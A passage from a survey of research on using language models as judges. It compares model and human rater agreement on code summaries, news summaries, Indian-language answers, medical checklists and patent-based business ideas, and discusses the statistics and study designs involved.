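An overall figure mixes items on which all raters agreed with items on which none did. To separate these, He and colleagues sorted the items by high, partial and low consensus. For code summaries, this depended on whether all three raters gave the same score, two did, or all three differed. For commit messages, it depended on whether the six scores were identical, differed by at most one point, or differed by two or more. Only 3–12% of summaries had low consensus, compared with 45% of messages when rated on what changed and 50% when rated on why.

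The way disputed summaries were chosen handicaps human raters, so GPT-4-turbo seems to outperform them at judging content adequacy. On these summaries, the model's alpha with the panel's median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while a held-out rater's was close to zero. The matched comparison does not remove this lead of about 0.43, because the handicap remains. If three people give a summary 1, 3 and 5, it counts as disputed because their scores are far apart. The person who gave it a 1 is then compared with a median of 4 from the other two. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the panel's median exactly, as would a fourth person who gave it a 3.

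To measure this effect, the researchers put one human rater in the judge's place and called a summary disputed if the other two raters disagreed. On disputed summaries, this person had an apparent lead over the other two of 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead over the same two raters on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python.

Each commit message had six raters. On why the code changed, GPT-4's alpha with the panel on disputed messages was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the raters and 0.57 for a held-out rater. GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03 when three raters determined which messages were disputed and the other three supplied the human baseline. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 in the comparison with individual raters, but that comparison did not use separate raters to choose the messages.

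Selecting only items on which everyone agreed favours the human raters, because a held-out rater then necessarily matches the rest perfectly. Selecting high-consensus items by the other raters' agreement alone lowered human agreement on commit messages from 1 to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 was still clearly behind. For readability, the same check reduced Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus code from 0.27 to 0.13, which is no longer statistically significant.

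### Newer models, and a single score

The original judges were fairly old models, so He and colleagues repeated the tests with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. All three scored significantly below the matched human baseline on every criterion. They did better than GPT-4 at judging what had changed (alphas of 0.45–0.54, against 0.41) but worse at judging why it had changed (0.60–0.64, against 0.75). On the conciseness of Java summaries, they scored 0.15, 0.24 and −0.01, compared with 0.45 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.56 for a held-out rater.

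This result shows that a more capable model will not necessarily reproduce a panel's scores more closely, but it does not show that the newer models understand code less well. The researchers reused the original prompts word for word, without tuning them for the newer models. Alpha also counts a score offset as disagreement, so a model that ranked the summaries well but marked them down for length could still get a low alpha.

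Two systems that combine several model ratings, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, also had mixed results. CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness and reached 0.52 on readability, above the held-out rater's 0.40, but its alphas for fluency were below 0.10. SE-Jury did well on readability but had negative alphas for conciseness.

The researchers also propose a single score, *Human-Ceiling Agreement* (HCA), for ranking many judges. For each item, C is the average distance between two raters' scores, and D is the average distance between the judge's score and a rater's. R is the distance expected from a random scorer, which ignores the item and uses each score as often as the raters do overall.

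HCA = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C), where w = max(0, R − C)

A judge gets 0 if it does no better than random, and 1 if it is as close to the raters as they are to each other. The weight w is large when raters agree and zero when they are further apart than random scores would be. The paper's example has three items on a scale from 1 to 5, and assumes that raters use all five scores equally often:

| Raters' scores | C | R | Weight | Judge's score | D |
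|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | not used |

The judge's HCA is (2 × 1 + 0.67 × 1) / (2 × 2 + 0.67 × 0.67), or 0.60. On the item with scores of 4, 4 and 3, the judge is closer to the raters than they are to each other, because it chose the middle of their scores. A judge can therefore score above 1 by predicting the middle well, even if it is no better than a person at judging quality.

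GPT-4's HCA was 0.87 for why the code changed and 0.75 for what changed. GPT-4-turbo's was 0.57–0.66 for content adequacy and 0.29–0.36 for conciseness. The three newer models had HCAs of 0.21–0.33 for the conciseness of Python summaries but below zero for Java summaries, where their scores were further from the raters' scores than random scores were. For readability, CodeVisionary reached 1.13 and SE-Jury 1.09. These high figures are weak evidence, because the raters disagreed so much that random scores were almost as close to the raters' scores as the raters' scores were to each other.

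### Two panels, two answers

Even when the comparison is fair, it remains an open question which people the judge should match. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares the same judge with each of the two panels that rated SummEval, a widely used set of 1,600 news summaries written by 16 systems from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

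| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | One crowdworker with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. A researcher would call it a reasonable judge if they had only the expert ratings, but useless if they had only the crowd ratings. Using a more capable model did not improve agreement with the crowd. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model tested to 0.55 for one 64 times larger, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.053.

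It would be natural to suspect that the crowdworkers scored at random, but random scorers would not correlate 0.62 with one another. Reliability estimates how well a panel's mean would match the mean of another panel recruited in the same way:

Rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For coherence, ratings from two crowdworkers correlated at 0.493, which gives a reliability of 0.83 for a panel of five. Ratings from two experts correlated at 0.559, which gives 0.79 for a panel of three. Both panels meet the usual standard for reliability, and correcting for noise in the ratings would barely change the difference between the judge's correlations with the two panels.

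The experts and the crowd responded to different things. Differences between the 16 summarising systems explained 18–34% of the variation in the experts' scores, depending on the criterion, but about 1% of the variation in the crowd's scores, no more than chance would produce. Differences between source articles explained 11–16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with 6% by chance. Raters swayed by how interesting a news story was, for example, would produce the crowd's pattern. They would agree with each other about which stories deserved high scores, but their scores would not help anyone choose between summarising systems.

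Narayanan ruled out some simpler explanations for the gap between crowd and expert scores. Crowd scores hardly correlated with summary length. The crowdworkers did show more halo than the experts, meaning that their general impression of a summary influenced their scores on every criterion. But if halo explained the gap, their overall scores should still have followed the experts' overall scores, and the correlation was only 0.07.

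Why the panels diverged remains unknown. Both had the same instructions, but the experts scored in two rounds and could see each other's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers scored once and anonymously. The experts' alpha rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, so part of their reliability may come from seeing each other's scores rather than from independent judgement. The data cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of the scoring procedure, or show that either panel was right. They also come from one dataset, one family of models and one prompt per criterion. Of 13 datasets that Narayanan checked, only SummEval allowed this test on individual items, because most others have a single panel or release only merged scores.

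Agreement with the experts is still the more useful figure for ranking summarising systems, since only the experts' scores distinguish between the systems. But a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete without a description of who the humans were and how they worked.

### When several scores are defensible

A single rater may find several answers reasonable for the same item, although the discussion so far has assumed that each rater has one true opinion of it. For example, a rater may think that an item deserves either a 3 or a 4, or that a comment is toxic on one reading and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, a revised version of the work on missing gold labels described earlier. It differs from disagreement, which occurs between raters, and it arises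 when an item lacks context or the rubric is vague.

Most studies make raters choose one answer, which hides the other answers they would have accepted. Suppose 40% of raters would accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30% would accept only "not toxic", and 30% would accept either. If those who accept either choose at random, 55% of all raters will answer "toxic". Suppose also that a judge, when asked many times, accepts the same answers in the same proportions but always answers "not toxic" when it accepts either. Only 40% of its answers will be "toxic". The majority answers then differ, so the study records a disagreement even though the judge and the raters accept the same answers at the same rates.

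The error can't be corrected from the forced answers alone, because a 55–45 split could also come from raters who each accept exactly one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that raters' full opinions can be recovered only if the task tells them how to answer when several options seem reasonable, for instance by choosing "maybe". A moderator who wants to remove anything that people could reasonably call toxic needs to know that 70% would accept that label, but the forced answers show 55%.

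In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight models, the researchers asked each model both to pick one answer and to list every reasonable answer. Models differed widely in how they resolved doubtful cases. When rating the fluency of summaries, models that picked the negative answer had an estimated chance of also accepting the positive one that ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across models. In a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight when forced to pick one answer, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. When the target was the full set of reasonable answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

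The 30% figure illustrates what can happen and is not a measured error rate. The existing datasets contained only forced answers from people, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater would also have accepted another answer. They varied that assumption over the range they had estimated for the models. When they assumed that few raters would have accepted a second answer, the best standard measure did nearly as well as the new method. That measure compares the whole distribution of forced answers instead of only the majority answer.

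Where the rubric leaves doubt about the right score, researchers can ask raters to mark every score they would accept. In these experiments, collecting both a single score and all acceptable scores for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the error in existing data. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to continuous scales. It also assumes that raters resolve their doubts in broadly similar ways.

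### The alternative annotator test

A firm that has found a suitable panel may simply want to know whether a judge could take the place of one of its members. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn that question into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and, in most of their experiments, 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

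1. Hold out one rater. For each item, measure how close the held-out rater's score is to the remaining raters' scores, and how close the judge's score is.
2. Give the judge a point if it is at least as close as the held-out rater, and give the rater a point if the rater is at least as close as the judge. Both get a point for a tie.
3. Calculate the share of items on which each got a point.
4. Test whether the judge's share is greater than the rater's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
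5. Repeat with every other rater held out, and correct for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of raters whom the judge beat in this sense. The judge passes if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

For example, suppose three raters give an idea 3, 4 and 4, and the judge gives it 4. If we hold out the rater who gave 3, the other two both gave 4, so only the judge gets a point. If we hold out one of the raters who gave 4, the judge and that rater gave the same score, so both get a point.

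Now suppose that over 100 ideas the judge is closer on 30, the held-out rater is closer on 40, and they tie on 30. Counting ties for both, the judge's share is 0.60 and the rater's is 0.70. The difference of 0.10 is within an allowance of 0.20, but with 100 ideas this could easily be luck (p is about 0.12), so the judge does not beat this rater. With the same proportions over 300 ideas, p falls to about 0.02 and the judge probably would. A judge can therefore "beat" a rater when it is slightly worse but much cheaper.

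Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance of 0.20 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.10 when they are crowdworkers, because experts cost more. This oddly sets the loosest standard where human judgement is most skilled. The choice matters because, in their experiments, almost every judge failed with an allowance below 0.05 and passed with one above 0.30.

The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where each item had only about two raters, so holding one out left a single person to compare with. Results also varied by criterion within a dataset:

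- On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on criteria about colour, but models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.
- On replies that offered emotional support to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity. On four of the ten criteria, including completeness, none did.
- On SummEval, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and consistency.

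The consistency scores in SummEval show a weakness of the test. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s, and it was at least as close to the panel as a held-out expert on 87% of items. The stronger models met that standard on only about 45% of items, because they gave a 5 to only about 30% of summaries. Yet Mistral's correlation with the experts over all four criteria was just 0.12. It passed on consistency largely by giving the most common score. The researchers suggest giving more weight to rare scores when one score dominates.

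The test also requires every rater to score enough of the same items, which raters on many panels don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original test, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human scores for each item, replaces one with the judge's score, and checks whether alpha falls. By default, it allows disagreement to grow by a tenth. If the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, which may rise to 0.44 in the mixed panel, so alpha may fall to 0.56.

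Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), or 95 (47%) when each model used the prompt that suited it best. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness or signs of loneliness. People agreed very closely on loneliness, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of three human scores with a model's lowered alpha to between 0.18 and 0.61.

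One dataset, of small photographs with known contents, made it possible to check the verdicts against the truth. People labelled the photographs correctly 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify competent judges when people are mostly right, but the test can't reveal mistakes that the judge shares with the panel.

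Passing also means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A judge that passes against a whole panel may still fail against particular groups within it. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot replies, four models passed against the full pool of raters, but only one passed when tested separately against each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

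## Do models match people when the text holds the answer?

If model judges do best where the text contains the answer, they should come closest to the human baseline on criteria such as clarity or instruction-following. A good test keeps the items, raters and judges the same and changes only the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, a 2026 Microsoft Research study, does this with answers in eight Indian languages.

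### One set of answers, three criteria

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had collected the answers and the human scores. Native speakers wrote questions about health, finance and local culture, such as how a debit card differs from a credit card, and language models answered them. Three native speakers, working on smartphones for the data company Karya, then scored each answer. The Microsoft researchers kept the 1,182 answers that all three raters had fully scored. They had DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B score the same answers, and reused GPT-4's scores from the original study. There were three criteria:

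- task quality, from 0 to 2, for how well the answer does what the question asks;
- linguistic acceptability, from 0 to 2, for how natural and grammatical it sounds to a native speaker;
- hallucinations, yes or no, for whether it contains made-up content.

The researchers classify task quality as objective, meaning it has a verifiable answer, and the other two criteria as subjective. Each correlation below is between two individual scorers, so pooling scores doesn't inflate the judges' results.

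| Criterion | Judge with rater | Rater with rater | Judge's share of the human level | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% | 0.530 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% | 0.349 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% | 0.356 |

On hallucinations and linguistic acceptability, the model judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but they agree with people much less. The judges' agreement on these criteria therefore comes mostly from something the human raters don't share.

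The raters also agreed less on these two criteria, which makes their scores harder to predict, but the difference remains when that noise is averaged out. By the pooling formula given earlier, a judge's correlation with the mean of a very large panel would be about 0.61 for task quality, 0.40 for hallucinations and 0.35 for linguistic acceptability.

The researchers also express agreement as an angle. They subtract a scorer's average from each of that scorer's 1,182 scores and treat the results as a vector. The cosine of the angle between two of these vectors is the Pearson correlation, so 0° means a perfect match, 60° a correlation of 0.5 and 90° no linear relation. In a matched comparison on task quality, the judges were only 4.3° further from the mean of two raters than the held-out rater was (60.7° against 56.4°). The gap was 9.3° on hallucinations (73.1° against 63.8°) and 11.0° on linguistic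 acceptability (75.4° against 64.4°). The best single judge was slightly closer than the held-out rater on task quality, at 55.3°, but no judge was closer on the other two criteria.

For a single criterion, the angle is the correlation in different units, so these gaps are not separate evidence. The pattern does hold in all three subject areas (health, finance and everyday life), where judges reached 85–92% of the human correlation on task quality and 49–66% on the other criteria.

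The judges compare less well with people on quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises scoring consistently higher or lower than the human raters. By this measure they reached 73% of the human level on task quality (0.339 against 0.464), 56% on hallucinations and 52% on linguistic acceptability. One reason may be that the judges bunch their scores, which on task quality spread only 69% as widely as a human rater's.

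### What "verifiable" meant

The order of the criteria seems to support the idea that judges do best when the answer is in the text, but this depends on what the raters were doing when they scored task quality and hallucinations.

Watts and colleagues told raters to give full marks for task quality only if the answer had no hallucinations, and 0 if it was entirely hallucinated. The raters therefore had to check facts for both criteria, which they did by searching online. Some found the idea of a hallucination tricky. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the prompt didn't allow the judges to browse.

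Hallucinations are therefore probably mislabelled as "subjective". If an answer gives the wrong date for a festival, that is a factual error, but a reader can't detect it from the answer alone. Under the classification used here, this criterion needs outside knowledge, which the judges had less access to than the raters did.

GPT-4's prompt also described a hallucination as content that goes beyond the input, whereas the raters looked for anything untrue. The input was only a question, so almost any useful answer would go beyond it. This difference could have lowered GPT-4's agreement with the raters, but it can't explain the results of the other four judges.

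Task quality isn't a clean example of a text-based criterion either. The researchers' examples of objective items include asking which documents a person needs to open a bank account and how the Kannada of northern Karnataka differs from that of Bengaluru. A reader can't tell from an answer alone whether its list of documents is complete. But these facts are widely known, and a model may well have learned them in training.

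The original study has some evidence that familiarity matters. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the raters over all three criteria using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several scorers, corrected for chance. Kappa was 0.37 on questions about health and finance but 0.24 on cultural questions. The raters' agreement with each other barely changed, at 0.49 and 0.47. In a separate task, GPT-4 and the raters chose the better of two answers or called a tie. When the raters had marked both answers as hallucinated, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for the raters.

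Linguistic acceptability is a more serious problem for the idea. A native speaker can judge it from the answer alone, yet this is where the model judges fell furthest short. Watts and colleagues read through some examples and found that GPT-4 was worse than people at noticing grammatical mistakes in Indian languages. The weakness may not be limited to those languages, since GPT-4-turbo also fell further behind people on the fluency of English code summaries than on their content.

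The Microsoft researchers' other dataset, of medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, has a similar pattern. Judges' average correlations with the human scores were 0.08 for clarity, 0.10 for helpfulness, 0.11 for accuracy and 0.12 for completeness. Clarity has the lowest correlation even though it is the easiest of these to see in the text. But the differences are small, and the published data don't identify individual raters, so there is no human baseline.

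The three criteria in the main dataset are also not fully independent. Raters could mark an answer as gibberish, which automatically gave it the worst score on every criterion. Gibberish is easy to recognise, so these answers may have raised human agreement on all three.

Collecting human scores first can give a team some warning of which criteria will be difficult. Across nine combinations of criterion and subject area, the judges' angles tended to be wider where raters agreed less, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The researchers propose a more complex predictor, based on how many independent patterns the raters' scores contain, but its relationship with the angle disappears once they account for rater agreement. It also separates task quality from the other two criteria but doesn't predict differences within those two.

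### Translation, summaries and search

Translation and summarisation should be good tests, because the judge has the source text and can compare the output with it. But recent studies often report only overall agreement, except for the SummEval panels and code summaries. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open-weight models score translations for adequacy, fluency and terminology, and summaries for qualities such as conciseness and coverage of the main ideas. They compared only the overall scores with human ones. The best prompting strategy, which gave the judge the role of an expert evaluator, had an average rank correlation of 0.483 with the human scores. It is hard to say whether this is good without knowing how well one person would have matched the same scores.

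Their results do show that a judge's scores can shift easily when the text stays the same. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Mehrabi and colleagues also cite a study of three Finno-Ugric languages in which judges scored grammar and fluency, but not coherence, consistently across languages. The consistency on grammar and fluency is encouraging, but a judge can be consistent across languages and still disagree with native speakers in each one.

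In search evaluation, a judge sees a query and a passage and decides how relevant the passage is, usually on a scale from 0 to 3. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) reports that earlier LLM judges reached a kappa of about 0.40 with human labels, which is moderate agreement. But when researchers used the LLM labels to rank search systems, the order was almost the same as with human labels. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was often above 0.9, which means more than 95% of pairs were in the same order.

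Averaging explains much of the difference. Errors on individual passages can cancel out when a system's score depends on thousands of passages, but not if the judge favours one system. In the Indian-language study, GPT-4's average rank was 1.4 places better when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were. Farzi and Dietz also cite research in which models wrongly marked passages as relevant that shared many words with a query but didn't answer it.

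Farzi and Dietz's method splits relevance into exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit, scores each separately, and has the model combine the scores. The human labels cover only overall relevance, so we can't tell from them which of the four criteria the model scores as a person would.

### Checklists written by physicians

A checklist replaces a broad score with many narrow yes-or-no questions. In the software-specification study described earlier, judges and people agreed on about 90% of such questions. OpenAI's HealthBench provides a larger and more demanding test of this agreement. It tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations, and according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it. GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets each criterion.

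To check GPT-4.1's grading, physicians also graded responses on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. At least two physicians judged each of 29,511 response-criterion pairs. In a reanalysis, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs.

HealthBench measures agreement with a score called macro-F1. For each label, F1 is:

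F1 = 2 × both / (judge + rater)

Here "both" is the number of items that the judge and the rater both gave that label, and "judge" and "rater" are the number of items that each gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "met" and F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. For the 100 product descriptions in the earlier example, F1 is 0.91 for passes but 0.20 for fails, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.56. A judge that passed everything would get a macro-F1 of 0.47.

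GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on the same physician verdicts. Gemma scored 0.698 against individual physicians, slightly higher than the 0.672 physicians scored against one another, though neither match was very close. A grader that always answered "met" would have scored about 0.44, because physicians considered 77% of the criteria met.

Physicians disagreed at broadly similar rates across HealthBench's seven themes, from 19.2% of cases for hedging (how the chatbot handles uncertainty) to 30.0% for context seeking (whether it asks for information it needs). Emergency referrals had the second-highest rate, at 25.8%.

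Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of people disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. The odds were no higher than usual when the information was sufficient but the medicine itself was uncertain. This fits the idea that people agree more when the text contains what they need. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest was specific to individual cases. People also disagreed slightly more on criteria that called for more of a value judgement, but this explained only about 1% of the variation.

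A newer Chinese-language benchmark provides human and model figures for each kind of criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models laboratory reports and had an automated grader check the models' responses against a physician-written checklist. Three other physicians graded the responses to 159 of the cases, which required 1,296 yes-or-no verdicts.

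The researchers compared the grader with the majority vote of these three physicians. They compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician decided whenever those two disagreed. This is also a majority of three, so the grader and the physicians were scored in nearly the same way. Overall, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.930 and the physicians' average was 0.904.

| What the criterion checks | Grader | Average physician |
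|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Avoiding critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| Stating the right rule and its source | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Clinical recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |

Both the grader and the physicians did best on calculations and worst on judging whether a response had applied the evidence properly to the patient. The grader scored below the physicians only on critical errors, and that shortfall may be due to chance, since the grader's confidence interval runs from 0.825 to 0.970. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating the grader's higher scores on the two evidence criteria as a sign of better judgement, because physicians themselves found these criteria hard to decide. All the graded responses came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

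These physicians agreed with each other far more than those in HealthBench. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because one study uses majority votes and the other individual verdicts. The criteria also differ. HealthBench tested its grader on general criteria that apply to many conversations, while Zhao and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each case and linked every medical claim to a passage of source text.

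A specific checklist gives the judge the answer, so the judge only has to check whether the response contains what the checklist describes. Otherwise, the judge would need medical knowledge to decide, for example, whether the response used the right rule for a patient's liver disease. High agreement therefore shows that the model can compare a response with a standard that physicians wrote, but not that it could have written the standard itself.

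Graders that match physicians equally well can still produce different totals. *MeditronFO* used Gemma to grade the model gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with OpenAI's published scores, which came from GPT-4.1. Gemma's total was 6.9 points higher on the full HealthBench and 11.6 points higher on its hardest cases, but 6.4 points lower on the criteria that several physicians agreed on. Differences between the responses graded in the two tests may explain part of this. Even so, subtracting a fixed amount from Gemma's scores wouldn't make them comparable with GPT-4.1's.

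### When a program should do the checking

Some criteria need no judgement. Anyone can check whether a text has more than 200 words by counting them, but language models are unreliable at this. They process text in fragments that don't always match whole words.

In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) tested how consistently models check such rules. Four models wrote 320 performance reviews and career statements for fictional employees. The same models then judged every text 90 times, answering yes-or-no questions about it and giving a reason for each answer. Some questions, such as whether a review stayed within 200 words, had checkable answers, and others concerned tone or style.

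For both kinds of question, more than 99% of repeated runs gave the same verdict on average. To measure whether the reasons were as consistent, Shergadwala grouped reasons that cited the same evidence and calculated the share of runs in the largest group.

| Question | Share of runs with the most common reason |
|---|---|
| Is the review within 200 words? | 19% |
| Is the career statement within its word limit? | 30% |
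| Is the career statement action-oriented? | 35% |
| Does the review avoid absolute terms such as "always"? | 47% |
| Does the review have exactly the required data fields? | 72% |
| Does the career statement have a punchy slogan? | 83% |
| Is the review valid JSON, a standard data format? | 88% |
| Does the review include at least two project examples? | 96% |

For a typical review, the judge's most common word count appeared in only about 17 of the 90 runs. The judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, but both are below the 200-word limit, so the verdict stays the same. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the inconsistent counts unless the review was close to the limit. At 198 words, for example, the same variation could change the verdict.

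The problem is therefore mainly with counting, and much less with format rules. But consistent reasons aren't necessarily correct, since a judge could repeat "this is valid JSON" every time without checking the syntax. The method is also stricter about some reasons than others, because two different word counts never match, while two general statements can match even if their wording differs slightly. Shergadwala didn't compare the verdicts with correct answers or human verdicts, so we can't tell from the study how often the judges were wrong.

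Even so, there is little reason to use a judge for a rule that a program can check exactly. Shergadwala recommends ordinary code for word limits, data formats and required phrases, and language models for tone, reading comprehension and complex grammar. Someone still has to define the rule, for example by deciding whether "follow-up" counts as one word or two, but the program will then apply it the same way to every text.

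Many criteria combine both kinds of check. A program can find the exact name of a project in a performance review, but it may miss a clear description that doesn't use the name. It can also count the words in a summary but can't determine whether the summary is too long for its reader, so a developer can leave only that question to a judge or a panel.

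## Can models judge the business merits of an idea?

In the 2025 patent competition, PBIG ("Product Business Idea Generation from Patents"), people and models scored the same business ideas on criteria ranging from clarity to market size. Each entry was at most 1,000 characters long, including its title, so scorers had to supply most of the facts about the market themselves.

### Six criteria and a filter

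Hirota and colleagues published this version of the rubric with their 2026 dataset:

| Criterion | Lowest score | Highest score | Who scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 1: not coherent language | 4: one concrete product is clear | Everyone |
| Technical validity | 1: the patent doesn't suit the use | 4: good enough for a production-level product | Technical experts |
| Innovativeness | 1: a well-known application | 5: potentially groundbreaking | Technical experts |
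| Competitive advantage | 1: easy to imitate, and the patent isn't essential | 4: hard to imitate, and the patent is essential | Technical experts |
| Need validity | 0: not a product for businesses | 3: large returns, both financial and otherwise | Business experts |
| Market size | 0: not a product for businesses | 3: almost all companies need it | Business experts |

In the 2025 guidelines, the first four scales also had a 0 for "cannot judge", and raters scored need and market size twice, once for consumers and once for businesses.

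The competitive advantage score combines two yes-or-no questions about whether the idea is hard to imitate and whether the patented technology is essential to it. In an example from the guidelines, technology that makes a car body lighter would be essential to a fuel-saving product because it makes a real difference to fuel consumption, while lighter loudspeakers would hardly affect it. An idea gets a 2 if the technology is essential but the idea is easy to imitate, and a 3 if the idea is hard to imitate but the technology is not essential. Two scorers who give the same idea a 2 and a 3 therefore disagree on both questions, even though their scores are only one point apart.

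The experts for the 2026 dataset had at least five years' experience in their field. Technical experts also needed peer-reviewed publications, and business experts needed a background in consulting or in developing new business. The dataset had 12 experts for ideas about language processing, 11 for computer science and 4 for materials chemistry. In the 2025 competition, the organisers showed raters two ideas at a time and asked which was better, but the raters agreed so little that the organisers switched to scores.

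Raters don't score every criterion for every idea. They all score specificity first, and an idea that gets a 1 or 2 receives no further scores from that rater. Technical experts score innovativeness and competitive advantage only if they give technical validity at least a 2. The 2025 rules exempted competitive advantage from the technical validity threshold, but required business raters to skip market size when the need was too weak.

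The filter saves time and avoids meaningless scores, but it can also make experts appear to agree less. Suppose two experts would both give four vague ideas a 1 for technical validity, and their pairs of scores for four clear ideas are 3 and 4, 4 and 3, 3 and 3, and 4 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha over all eight ideas is 0.93. If the vague ideas go unscored, alpha drops to 0.13, although the experts' opinions haven't changed. A judge that was good at spotting unworkable ideas would also get little credit for it, because many of those ideas have no human score to match.

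### How much the experts agreed

Alpha between the experts was often close to zero. The figures below come from Hirota and colleagues' overview of the 2025 competition and their larger 2026 dataset.

| Criterion | Language processing, 2025 | Computer science, 2025 | Materials, 2025 | Language processing, 2026 | Materials, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.19 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
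| Technical validity | −0.50 | 0.78 | 0.19 | −0.03 | −0.28 |
| Innovativeness | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.56 | −0.80 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Need validity | – | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.05 |
| Market size | – | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.08 |

The 2025 alphas for computer science range from 1 (perfect agreement) on innovativeness to −0.80 on competitive advantage. These extremes suggest that very few ideas had two scores to compare, so the 2026 figures deserve more weight. Innovativeness is the only criterion with a positive alpha in every column, which is surprising if novelty is a matter of taste.

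Experts hardly agreed on specificity at all, which is just as surprising, because it depends on the text more than any other criterion does. The likely reason is that language models wrote the ideas, and they seldom produce incoherent text. Most ideas therefore probably deserve a 3 or a 4, and the rater only has to decide whether the description brings to mind one product or several, which sensible readers can easily disagree about.

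Some of the disagreement arises because some experts score more strictly than others. Hirota and colleagues found that experts' average scores varied widely, especially for need and market size. Suppose one expert gives five ideas 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, while another gives them 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. Both put the ideas in the same order, but alpha is −0.10.

The researchers therefore also checked whether pairs of experts favoured the same ideas. For each pair, they listed the ideas that each expert had scored above that expert's own median, then divided the number of ideas on both lists by the number on at least one. Agreement looked better by this measure, and they conclude that the experts share some sense of which ideas are stronger. That may be true, but random scores give an alpha of about 0, while two random halves of the same list score about one third on the overlap measure. So the higher figure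 does not by itself show that the experts agree more about the best ideas than about exact scores.

### Nine experts and a small model

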